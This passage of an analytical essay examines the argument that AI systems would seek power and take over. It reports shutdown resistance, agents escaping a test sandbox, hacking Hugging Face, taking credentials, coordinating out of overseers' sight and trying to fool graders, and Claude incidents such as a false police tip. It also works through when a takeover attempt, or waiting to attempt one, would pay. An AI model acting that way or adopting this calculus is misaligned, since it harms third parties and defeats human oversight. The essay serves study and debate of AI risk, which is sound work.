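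Palisade got less reassuring results in its own follow-up, which told models that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". This mostly reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade thought that neither survival behaviour nor unclear instructions could be the whole explanation. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own in its version of the experiment. A small change in phrasing therefore made a large difference, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive but is consistent with a weak one.

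A reader of the Google DeepMind study objected that it had tested the wrong idea. The reader argued that instrumental convergence is about whether models resist shutdown because it gets in the way of their tasks, and that Gemini's reasoning showed this. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning in this case, the reader added, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with some task. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow tendency to resist shutdown when it would stop a particular task from a general tendency, learned in training, for a model to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The narrow tendency was enough to explain the results, so the researcher no longer counted them as evidence for the general one.

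The reader interprets the thesis correctly. Even the models' perfect compliance after submitting their answers fits it, because survival was no longer useful to them. But the researcher has the stronger argument about danger. Resistance that ends when the task does, or when someone gives a clear order, is very different from the behaviour of Bostrom's pi-calculating system. At most, these experiments show a mild form of Goal Pursuit, in models that gave clear instructions priority over finishing their maths.

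### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated computers where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) in August. On the same day, two employees of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and one from Redwood Research published a separate investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

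OpenAI was measuring its models' skill at hacking, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It gave each agent (a single run of a model) software with a known security flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, and was told that any other method would fail. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

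Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents rarely gave up, and on July 8, one that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave a request for help where other agents could see it. Others soon replied, and by July 13 roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

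The agents became surprisingly well organised. Some specialised in particular problems, and a few coordinators assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents set up personal mailboxes and developed rules for sharing equipment, but they also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such grader, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool one, and they turned to Hugging Face partly in the hope of learning how it worked.

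About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but none of this raised their scores. An alert on July 19 then led the company to stop the tests.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

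Training had encouraged at least some of this. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for setting one. The agent took full control of its computer, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level in that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

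The agents readily adopted each other's goals, which made things worse. One agent paused because it recognised that its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though somebody with authority had given permission.

OpenAI's most relevant finding for the convergence thesis is that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". METR looked at the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, but 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Many had no clear idea how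 breaking into Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something useful.

These counts are rough. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify them, and didn't have time to check its classifications of motives carefully. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no case of it lying.

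Survival mattered less to the agents than the blackmail study might suggest. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help others cheat. One had a large budget left but thought its prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it had spoiled its chance of passing, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This fits Bostrom's view that survival is only a means, but that view doesn't explain why the agent wanted to help the others. METR found that agents often shared discoveries when doing so didn't help their own tasks, and it noticed no free-riding. This mixture of motives looks more like the complicated psychology Amodei describes than a machine maximising one score.

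Most agents also recognized that they were doing something wrong, or at least something nobody had asked for. A few refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, on the grounds that this would be manipulation, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But such objections rarely had much effect. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six cases in all the transcripts where an agent considered alerting a human.

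### Unintended actions by Claude

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and got past limits on its own web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

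Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which concerned the murder. On the police tip form, the model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions prohibited several things, such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions".

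The false tip does not appear to involve any pursuit of power. The model was asked to produce an example of a task and thoughtlessly did so on a live website. The workarounds are better evidence for instrumental convergence, because Claude was trying to get data for another purpose and treated a restriction as an obstacle.

Claude had also caused more serious incidents during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models broke into real systems. Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic stresses that the models kept working on the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never coordinated with other agents or hid evidence. But confusion about the simulation can't fully explain the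 attacks, because when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that it was more likely to do real harm and attacked anyway.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same model with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

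### Convergence or learned cheating?

Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was, "from the agent's point of view, an attempt to cheat the evaluation" (quoted by the security company ZeroPath). Earlier tests by METR support this conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat so often in those tests that METR couldn't confidently measure the model's abilities. The agents in the Hugging Face incident researched ways to falsify records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the automated grader, not people. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports any agent seeking lasting control over humans.

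Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the same events as a textbook case of what theorists had warned about. On this account, training a model to succeed at tasks gives it goals at several levels: succeeding at the current task, doing the sorts of things that brought success before, and gaining capabilities that make success more likely in general.

These views are closer than they first appear, because "cheating" describes the agents' final goal, a passing score, while convergence concerns the steps they took to reach it. Breaking into another company's servers to pass a test is a fair example of the kind of step Bostrom had in mind, even if the agent started with no plan to gain power. Showing that the agents only wanted to cheat therefore doesn't refute the convergence thesis.

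The main disagreement is about how far the behaviour will spread. If agents seek access because they can work out that it helps, they should seek it on many kinds of difficult task, and more effectively as they improve. If they seek it because training happened to reward probing and shortcuts, the behaviour should be most common in situations like those in training, and developers could reduce it by changing what they reward.

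OpenAI's records contain some support for the broader prediction. In May, one agent tried to break through its restrictions because it couldn't open the links in a spreadsheet task. Another sought help from other agents because it needed a missing protein file. With the social media post and the hacking tests, that makes four quite different tasks in which agents sought unauthorised access or help. Bostrom's thesis predicts this pattern, but all the agents came from one company's training and testing, and some of them had received rewards for similar behaviour.

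There is also good evidence that the tendency depends on circumstances. OpenAI found that its models' propensity to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from its public products. A strong, general drive for power would presumably be harder to suppress. However, unclear instructions might excuse Gemini's behaviour in the shutdown experiment, but not the Hugging Face attack, because the agents in that attack recognised that they were exceeding their instructions and kept going.

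The incident also complicates Thorstad's distinction between subgoals that help and subgoals that agents pursue. The agents were wrong about the grader, so they pursued access that didn't help them at all. The incident counts more strongly against his bank example, because many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and did it anyway for a test score. Their scruples restrained them much less than Thorstad's restrain him from robbing banks, although the damage was far below the scale his strongest claim requires.

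One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot, and has begun rewarding models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is impossible. This change should test the two explanations better than the incident did. If the behaviour came mainly from bad rewards, models trained this way should stop seeking unauthorised access even on unfamiliar tasks. If they stop only where the new training applies and find other routes elsewhere, the convergence explanation will look stronger.

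## When an AI system would have reason to attempt takeover

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were after a test score, not control of the world. Attempting takeover would be much riskier, because a system that tries and fails could lose everything it has. A system might see that controlling the world would help with its goals and still decide not to try.

Carlsmith now regards the discussion of instrumental convergence as one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report, partly because it wasn't explicit enough about an AI system's decision whether to attempt takeover. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he listed the conditions that must hold before an attempt makes sense from the system's point of view, and he revised the list in February 2025.

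### Carlsmith's prerequisites

To meet the *agency* prerequisites, the system must be able to search for plans, compare them and carry them out, and its plans must drive its behaviour. A language model, for example, might write a good business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. The system must also stick to its plan, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops.

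The system must also consider takeover as a possible plan. Someone fetching coffee doesn't think of seizing the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea immediately if it came up. Carlsmith is more worried about a system that would choose takeover if it thought of it. He compares such a system to a sociopath who feels no guilt but has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour. People would be safe from the system only while it overlooked the option.

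The *motivation* prerequisites are that the system cares about some outcome in the world, and cares about it over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into other computers, even if they would be useful.

Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet or nearly meet these conditions, because an assistant that can run a business needs almost all of them. He is less sure about the time horizon. People may want a system to manage their retirement savings, but hardly anyone wants one that tries to make as much money as possible forever.

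But training meant to make a system decent could also give it the long-term concerns that a takeover plan requires. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in reply that developers train systems to care about the law and about not harming people, and those values have no end date. Carlsmith later gave the similar example of a model that takes "harmlessness" to include minimising harm in the distant future.

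A system meets the *incentive* prerequisites if its best takeover plan is better, by its own standards, than its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks people have paid too little attention to this condition. He illustrates it with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she succeeded, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Besides her chance of success, four things matter to her decision, and each has a counterpart for an AI system.

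| Factor | The employee | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How much she likes her present job and salary | How well it can do without taking over |
| Ambition | How much she wants $10 million and a life on the run | How much it values the world it would control |
| Inhibition | How much she dislikes lying and stealing | How much it dislikes what it would have to do |
| Failure aversion | How much she fears being caught | How much it wants to avoid a failed attempt |

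### How likely success must be

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Let failure be worth 0 to the system and success be worth 1. Let c be the value of its best cooperative option, and p its chance of success. If the system dislikes the means it would have to use, let k be the cost it bears for using them, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The attempt is then worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − k = p − k

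and it pays only if p > c + k.

Suppose the system has no inhibitions, so k is 0. It has reason to attempt takeover if its chance of success is above 10% when cooperation is worth 0.1, or above 90% when cooperation is worth 0.9. If k is 0.2, these thresholds rise to 30% and 110%, so when cooperation is worth 0.9 the system has no reason to attempt takeover even if success is certain.

The threshold also rises if failure would be worse. If failure is worth −1 instead of 0, perhaps because developers would retrain the system to work against its old goal, even the first system without inhibitions needs a chance of success above 55%.

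c depends heavily on the kind of goal the system has. For the earlier system that needed only a quadrillion digits of pi and could rent computers, c is 0.9. For the one that wanted as many digits as possible, c is less than one in a million, because renting yields so few digits compared with seizing every computer on Earth. That system has reason to attempt takeover at almost any chance of success. Open-ended goals are therefore dangerous partly because anything a system can get peacefully is worth very little to it compared with what takeover would bring.

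The value of success also depends on what kind of takeover is available. Carlsmith imagines someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom but could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, and so would win only a wasteland. A system that needs partners with different goals has to share the proceeds. If ten systems divided the world equally, one that valued resources in proportion to their amount would get only a tenth of the value of controlling all of it. It would have no reason to join if it could get that much by cooperating with humans.

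Cooperation is less reassuring when a system may be waiting to attempt takeover later. Suppose it has a 20% chance of success today and expects to have an 80% chance in two years. If there is a 75% chance that nobody replaces or retrains it before then, waiting is worth at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so it should wait. If there is only a 10% chance that it will last that long, waiting for the later attempt is worth just 0.08. If it has no better way to cooperate, it should try now. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the system waits. One reader of Carlsmith's framework, writing as RobertM, expects misaligned systems to choose plans that look benign and also "tilt the playing field further in the AI's favor".

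RobertM also expects c to be close to zero, because the system's values would hardly overlap with ours and people couldn't credibly promise it a share of the future. On this view, even a modest chance of success would give the system reason to attempt takeover.

### Easy and non-easy takeover

Carlsmith calls power-seeking *easy* if an attempt is highly likely to succeed, and *non-easy* if it has a real chance of success but could well fail. For example, someone might get away with robbing the local chemist's, but the risk of being caught still affects whether it's worth doing.

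He argues that the classic argument, in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing, assumes that takeover is easy and that the system can choose from many routes. Together these assumptions remove most of the factors in the employee's decision. A system that is nearly certain to succeed has little reason to fear failure, and with many routes available, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. For example, a system with a strict rule against lying might find a way to mislead people that doesn't meet its own definition of a lie.

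Then p is close to 1 and k is close to 0, so an attempt is worthwhile if c is less than 1. The system needs to prefer the world after takeover only slightly. A weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to make that plausible, which fits Tarsney's finding that near-absolute power is attractive to agents with almost any goal. This also partly answers Thorstad's objection that nobody has established a form of convergence strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe, because a strong form wouldn't be necessary if p and k had these values.

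Bostrom argues that a system with a limited target would keep gathering resources to be surer of meeting it, but whether this gives it reason to attempt takeover depends heavily on takeover being free of risk. Suppose the target is a single paperclip, and the system has a 99.99% chance of having one if it does nothing. If an attempt at takeover has even a 1% chance of ending with the system switched off and the paperclip destroyed, attempting it lowers the system's chance of success to about 99%, so it should leave the world alone.

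Other motives can also outweigh a small gain from takeover. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain, but it would mean a month away from home, hacking computers and building infrastructure. This person will probably stay at home, even with no moral objection to world conquest.

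The claim about many routes is open to doubt even for a very capable system. Carlsmith suggests that if developers had good control over a system's inhibitions, they could cover most routes by making it averse to hacking, manipulating people, anything its users wouldn't approve of, and takeover itself. A system can't get around an aversion to takeover by choosing a different route, because every route ends in takeover. It might still build a successor without the aversion, unless it were averse to that too. And developers can't make a system averse to everything, since it has to do useful work.

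Takeover may also never be easy. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks seizing military power would be very difficult even for an AI system that wanted it.

Carlsmith doesn't think there is a clean argument for expecting an attempt if takeover isn't easy. He sees a list of difficulties in controlling a system's goals and circumstances, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier. This is a significant concession, because his 2021 argument was meant to work even if no single system was far ahead of all others. A group of systems that could coordinate easily would be in much the same position as a single dominant one. But anyone who predicts such coordination has to explain why all the systems would be misaligned, and why they would make a deal with each other rather than a deal that left humans a share. Copies of the same model might share a goal, but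 not if each copy wanted power for itself.

On this calculation, developers can make a takeover attempt less attractive by lowering its chance of success, improving what a system gets by cooperating, or strengthening its aversion to harmful methods. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime similarly, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks people in the debate too often assume that safety must come entirely from perfect motives or entirely from perfect restraints.

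### The case for trade

Matthew Barnett, who also replied to Carlsmith's 2024 framework, thinks that c will usually be high. A system that wants paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. A war would use up its resources and provoke resistance from everyone whose plans it threatened, including other AI systems with strange goals. Someone might discover the plot early, or the system might lose. Barnett therefore expects trade and compromise to be better for most systems, even if they care nothing for people. If there were a war, he would expect humans and AI systems on both sides.

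Kokotajlo replied that this only denies that takeover would be easy. Barnett disagreed, because takeover can be easy and still not be worthwhile. As a system gets stronger, it can also get better terms through compromise, so c rises along with p in the calculation. A system with a 99% chance of winning therefore has no reason to fight if it can get 99.5% of what it wants peacefully.

Barnett's objection concerns violent or unlawful takeover, and he concedes that it doesn't cover people voluntarily handing over control. Kokotajlo's examples show why that matters. AI systems might spread an ideology so compelling that people would willingly starve to let a robot economy grow. Or they might get politicians to legalise self-replicating seabed factories' release of heat that would boil the oceans. Barnett would count the second case as violent and unlawful, but a system could prefer legal methods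 and still leave people with nothing.

An AI system can't own anything under present law, which is an obstacle to the trade Barnett describes. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this makes conflict more likely. AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. That gives the system a strong incentive to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down.

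Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. The made-up payoffs below have this structure, with the AI side's payoff listed first.

| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans don't attack, the AI side gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if neither had attacked.

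A promise not to attack doesn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it, the other wouldn't survive to enforce it. Threatening AI systems with punishment adds little deterrence when they already expect to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would be enough. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew more powerful, and it would benefit the systems only at humans' expense.

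One proposal would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. People could then trade computing power for a cure for a disease, for example, and a court could enforce the bargain. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and war would destroy the value of all future exchanges. Suppose this trade raises each side's payoff from 3 to 7 when both keep the peace. Attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth 5, so neither side has a reason to attack first.

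With these numbers, however, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Trade makes peace stable only if both sides already trust each other. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways even with such rights.

### When humans have little to bargain with

Defenders of the takeover argument reply that trade protects people only while they have something to offer or can inflict significant losses in a war. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses a standard bargaining model that helps show how this works. Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 1. The AI side has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI side and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the human side. Both prefer any peaceful division that gives the AI side between 0.5 and 0.7.

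Suppose the AI side has a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1% of what is at stake by fighting. It can expect 98% from war, so it will accept peace only if people settle for 2% or less. Barnett is right that a peaceful bargain can still exist, but people's share shrinks as they lose the ability to resist. Goldstein limits his analysis to systems with roughly human-level power for a related reason. He says bargaining models don't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

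Goldstein thinks war is relatively likely even between well-matched sides, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If each side in the first example believed it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 0.6 from war, and no division of 1 can give both sides that much. AI capabilities may also grow quickly, so people might refuse a fair bargain today because they expect the AI side to demand better terms once it is stronger. And the two sides may struggle to agree on limits to a war, such as sparing each other's cities, if AI systems have no cities or civilians of their own.

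Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to trade for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can design 100 circuits or inspect 50 shipments, while a person can design 1 circuit or inspect 5 shipments. The system is better at both jobs, but it could design two circuits in the time it takes to inspect one shipment. If it gives a person one circuit for each inspection instead, it gains a circuit each time, and the person gets five circuits an hour instead of designing one.

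This shows that the system does better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that trading is better than taking the land and energy that people live on. If the system could use those resources to run a machine that inspected 20 shipments an hour, it might gain more by replacing the person.

Barnett replies that people already live among powerful agents who don't share their values. The rest of humanity could easily overpower him, but hasn't. Laws and property rights let people with conflicting aims get much of what they want without fighting, and the weak benefit from them too. AI systems of unequal strength might want similar protection from one another. A weaker system that helped a stronger one dispossess humanity would have reason to worry that it would be next.

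History gives this argument only partial support. Empires have often seized land from people who couldn't resist, while respecting their own citizens' property rights. Inequality between humans also has limits, because even the richest person depends on farmers, engineers and police officers. An automated economy might not depend on people at all. Institutions are most likely to protect humans if many AI systems of similar strength need one another and would lose out by changing the rules. They would offer little protection from a single system that could ignore everyone else.

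### Misguided attempts

The calculation assumes that a system judges its chances reasonably well. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that dangerous attempts could come from systems that don't. Current models can be excellent at self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a step helps with a larger plan. Such a model could succeed at each dangerous step of a plan that had no plausible chance of working.

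Such a model might seek power without first working out that power would be useful. Taylor thinks it could acquire the tendency from a character it learned to imitate, or from reinforcement learning. Carlsmith also thinks training could make a system value power for its own sake, but points out that this would need a different argument, about which motives training produces.

Poor judgement alone could cause an attempt. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.1 to a system without inhibitions, and its true chance of taking over is one in a thousand. It should cooperate, but if it believes its chance is 40%, it will try to take over. The Hugging Face attack was somewhat similar on a smaller scale, since the agents were pursuing access that couldn't help them.

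Taylor concludes that the danger begins before any system could rationally expect to succeed. If so, the third link of the argument doesn't require a good chance of success. The fourth still does, because a hopeless attempt doesn't end in takeover, although it could do great damage before failing. Errors of judgement could also make a system overlook a real opportunity or underestimate its chances.

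Misguided attempts would also be harder to deter, because rewarding a system well for cooperating, or making failure more unpleasant, works only if the system weighs its options sensibly. Taylor therefore recommends more emphasis on limiting what systems can do, which would also help prepare for systems that can judge their chances accurately.

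## How an AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage

The fourth step of the argument is that some AI system, or several together, could become strong enough for a takeover attempt to succeed. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

Whether a system has a decisive strategic advantage depends on what everyone else has. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant system may have to be safe from every attack others could make, now or later. A system that destroyed both civilisation and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Someone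 who rejects this step of the argument therefore still has to consider catastrophes that leave nobody in charge.

### Self-improvement and takeoff

The main way Bostrom describes for an AI system to gain a decisive strategic advantage is repeated self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

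The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is known as takeoff. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out Bostrom's account of how fast it would be:

rate of intelligence change = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. If a laboratory applies 100 units of effort a month and each point of improvement takes 10, the system gains 10 points a month. Once the system does the design work itself, every gain in ability adds to optimization power, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast.

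Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. He thinks it is highly likely to be one of the two. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Hardly anyone thinks intelligence could become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that people who use such models expect them to fit only part of the path, before growth runs into some limit.

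Ord argues that the most important limit may be the time it takes to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time. Suppose each AI system is twice as capable as the one before and takes half as long to build, starting at 12 months. The total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 24, so infinitely many generations would fit into two years. But if no generation can take less than a month, growth settles at one doubling a month, which is extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

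Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but finding a better method of pre-training takes months, and designing the next kind of chip-making machine can take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, then continue at a steady machine-speed rate, and finally level off.

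### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad thinks growth in AI capabilities would slow long before it produced anything like a superintelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because the industry spent so much more on research. An AI may be a better researcher than a human, but it would still find that the easy discoveries had already been made.

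A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of the whole process. If developers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Hardware is an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck, because new chips require mines, factories and power stations.

Rapid growth often stops for reasons like these. World population had been growing faster and faster, and in 1960 a well-known model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. It is now expected to level off at around 11 billion.

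Thorstad applies the same test to Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggests, for example, that engineers could quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain by simplifying it, or improve a system trained on a small database by giving it a whole library. Thorstad agrees that such gains are plausible, but argues that they are the easiest ones to find and so give no reason to expect rapid improvement to continue through many rounds.

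His objections are strong against the claim that AI will become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people in one uninterrupted run, but weaker against the fourth link, which depends on how far ahead of its rivals a system gets. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would produce a decade of progress every year. That might be enough to make an ordinary lead dangerous.

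### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one some months behind the other, and capability doubles at a steady rate. The leader's advantage at any moment is

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every year, a system with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times (2^6) as capable, even though the rival has not slowed down and is still six months behind. Faster growth could therefore turn a modest lead into a decisive one before anyone caught up.

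Copying reduces the ratio just as quickly, because a rival that steals or imitates the leader's work trails by less time, and each month matters a great deal when progress is fast.

| Capability doubles every | Rival is behind by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 6 months | 1.4 |
| Month | 6 months | 64 |
| Month | 2 months | 4 |
| Month | 2 weeks | 1.4 |

A project that doubles its capabilities every month but leaks its advances every two weeks has no larger an advantage than one that doubles its capabilities every year and has a six-month lead.

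The size of the advantage also depends on what is doubling. If it is the amount of work a system can do, a ratio of 64 is like having 64 times as many staff. But Thorstad cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures. Suppose each doubling adds 60 points on a scale like chess ratings, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about 90% of the time. A ratio of 1.4 is then worth 30 points and a 54% chance of winning, and a ratio of 64 is worth 360 points and an 89% chance. Even with the larger lead, the system runs a real risk of losing, which affects its decision whether to try.

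The advantage would also be temporary if progress levels off as Ord expects. A rival six months behind would reach the same plateau six months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then, or use it to hold the rival back.

### Can one project keep its discoveries to itself?

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, argues that intelligence depends on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single insight supplies most of them. He expects projects to copy, buy and sell these pieces, so that an advance in one place soon raises ability in others. He therefore expects growth to speed up across the whole economy, as it did after the Industrial Revolution, and doesn't expect one small group to leave everyone else behind.

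Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted much of this picture but tried to show that it didn't rule out a decisive lead. He assumed that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that during the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough. He put the chance that a single project or AI system would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

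Kokotajlo argued that to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a project only had to keep its own inventions secret while using everyone else's. He was replying to a common objection that the project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the world publishes 100 ideas a year, the leading project finds 20 more and hides them, and the runner-up finds and hides 15. After three years the leader has 360 ideas and the runner-up has 345, even though the leader found only a small share of the total.

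He expected leaks to be manageable because a tenfold speedup in research would not make spies work ten times faster. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains a serious mistake he later found in this argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In the example, the runner-up gains 115 ideas a year, so it needs about seven weeks to make up the 15 it lacks. If the world starts publishing 1,000 ideas a year and the hidden discoveries stay the same, the runner-up needs only five days to make up the same 15.

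He compares this to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind provides nine tenths of the acceleration for both, the front car pulls only slightly further ahead, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. Similarly, if rivals immediately benefited from nine tenths of the leader's six doublings, the leader would keep only 0.6 of a doubling to itself, and the ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 64.

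This is close to Hanson's point, and Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He still thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive strategic advantage. He also expected decisive leads to be more likely than in the past, because the leaks and spying that spread ideas would probably not speed up as much as the research.

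The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose forecast was Kokotajlo's starting point, agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and easily win a war, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company could gain control of a government without fighting, through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks. He usually imagined that AI systems had already gained control of the company.

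### Many copies instead of one genius

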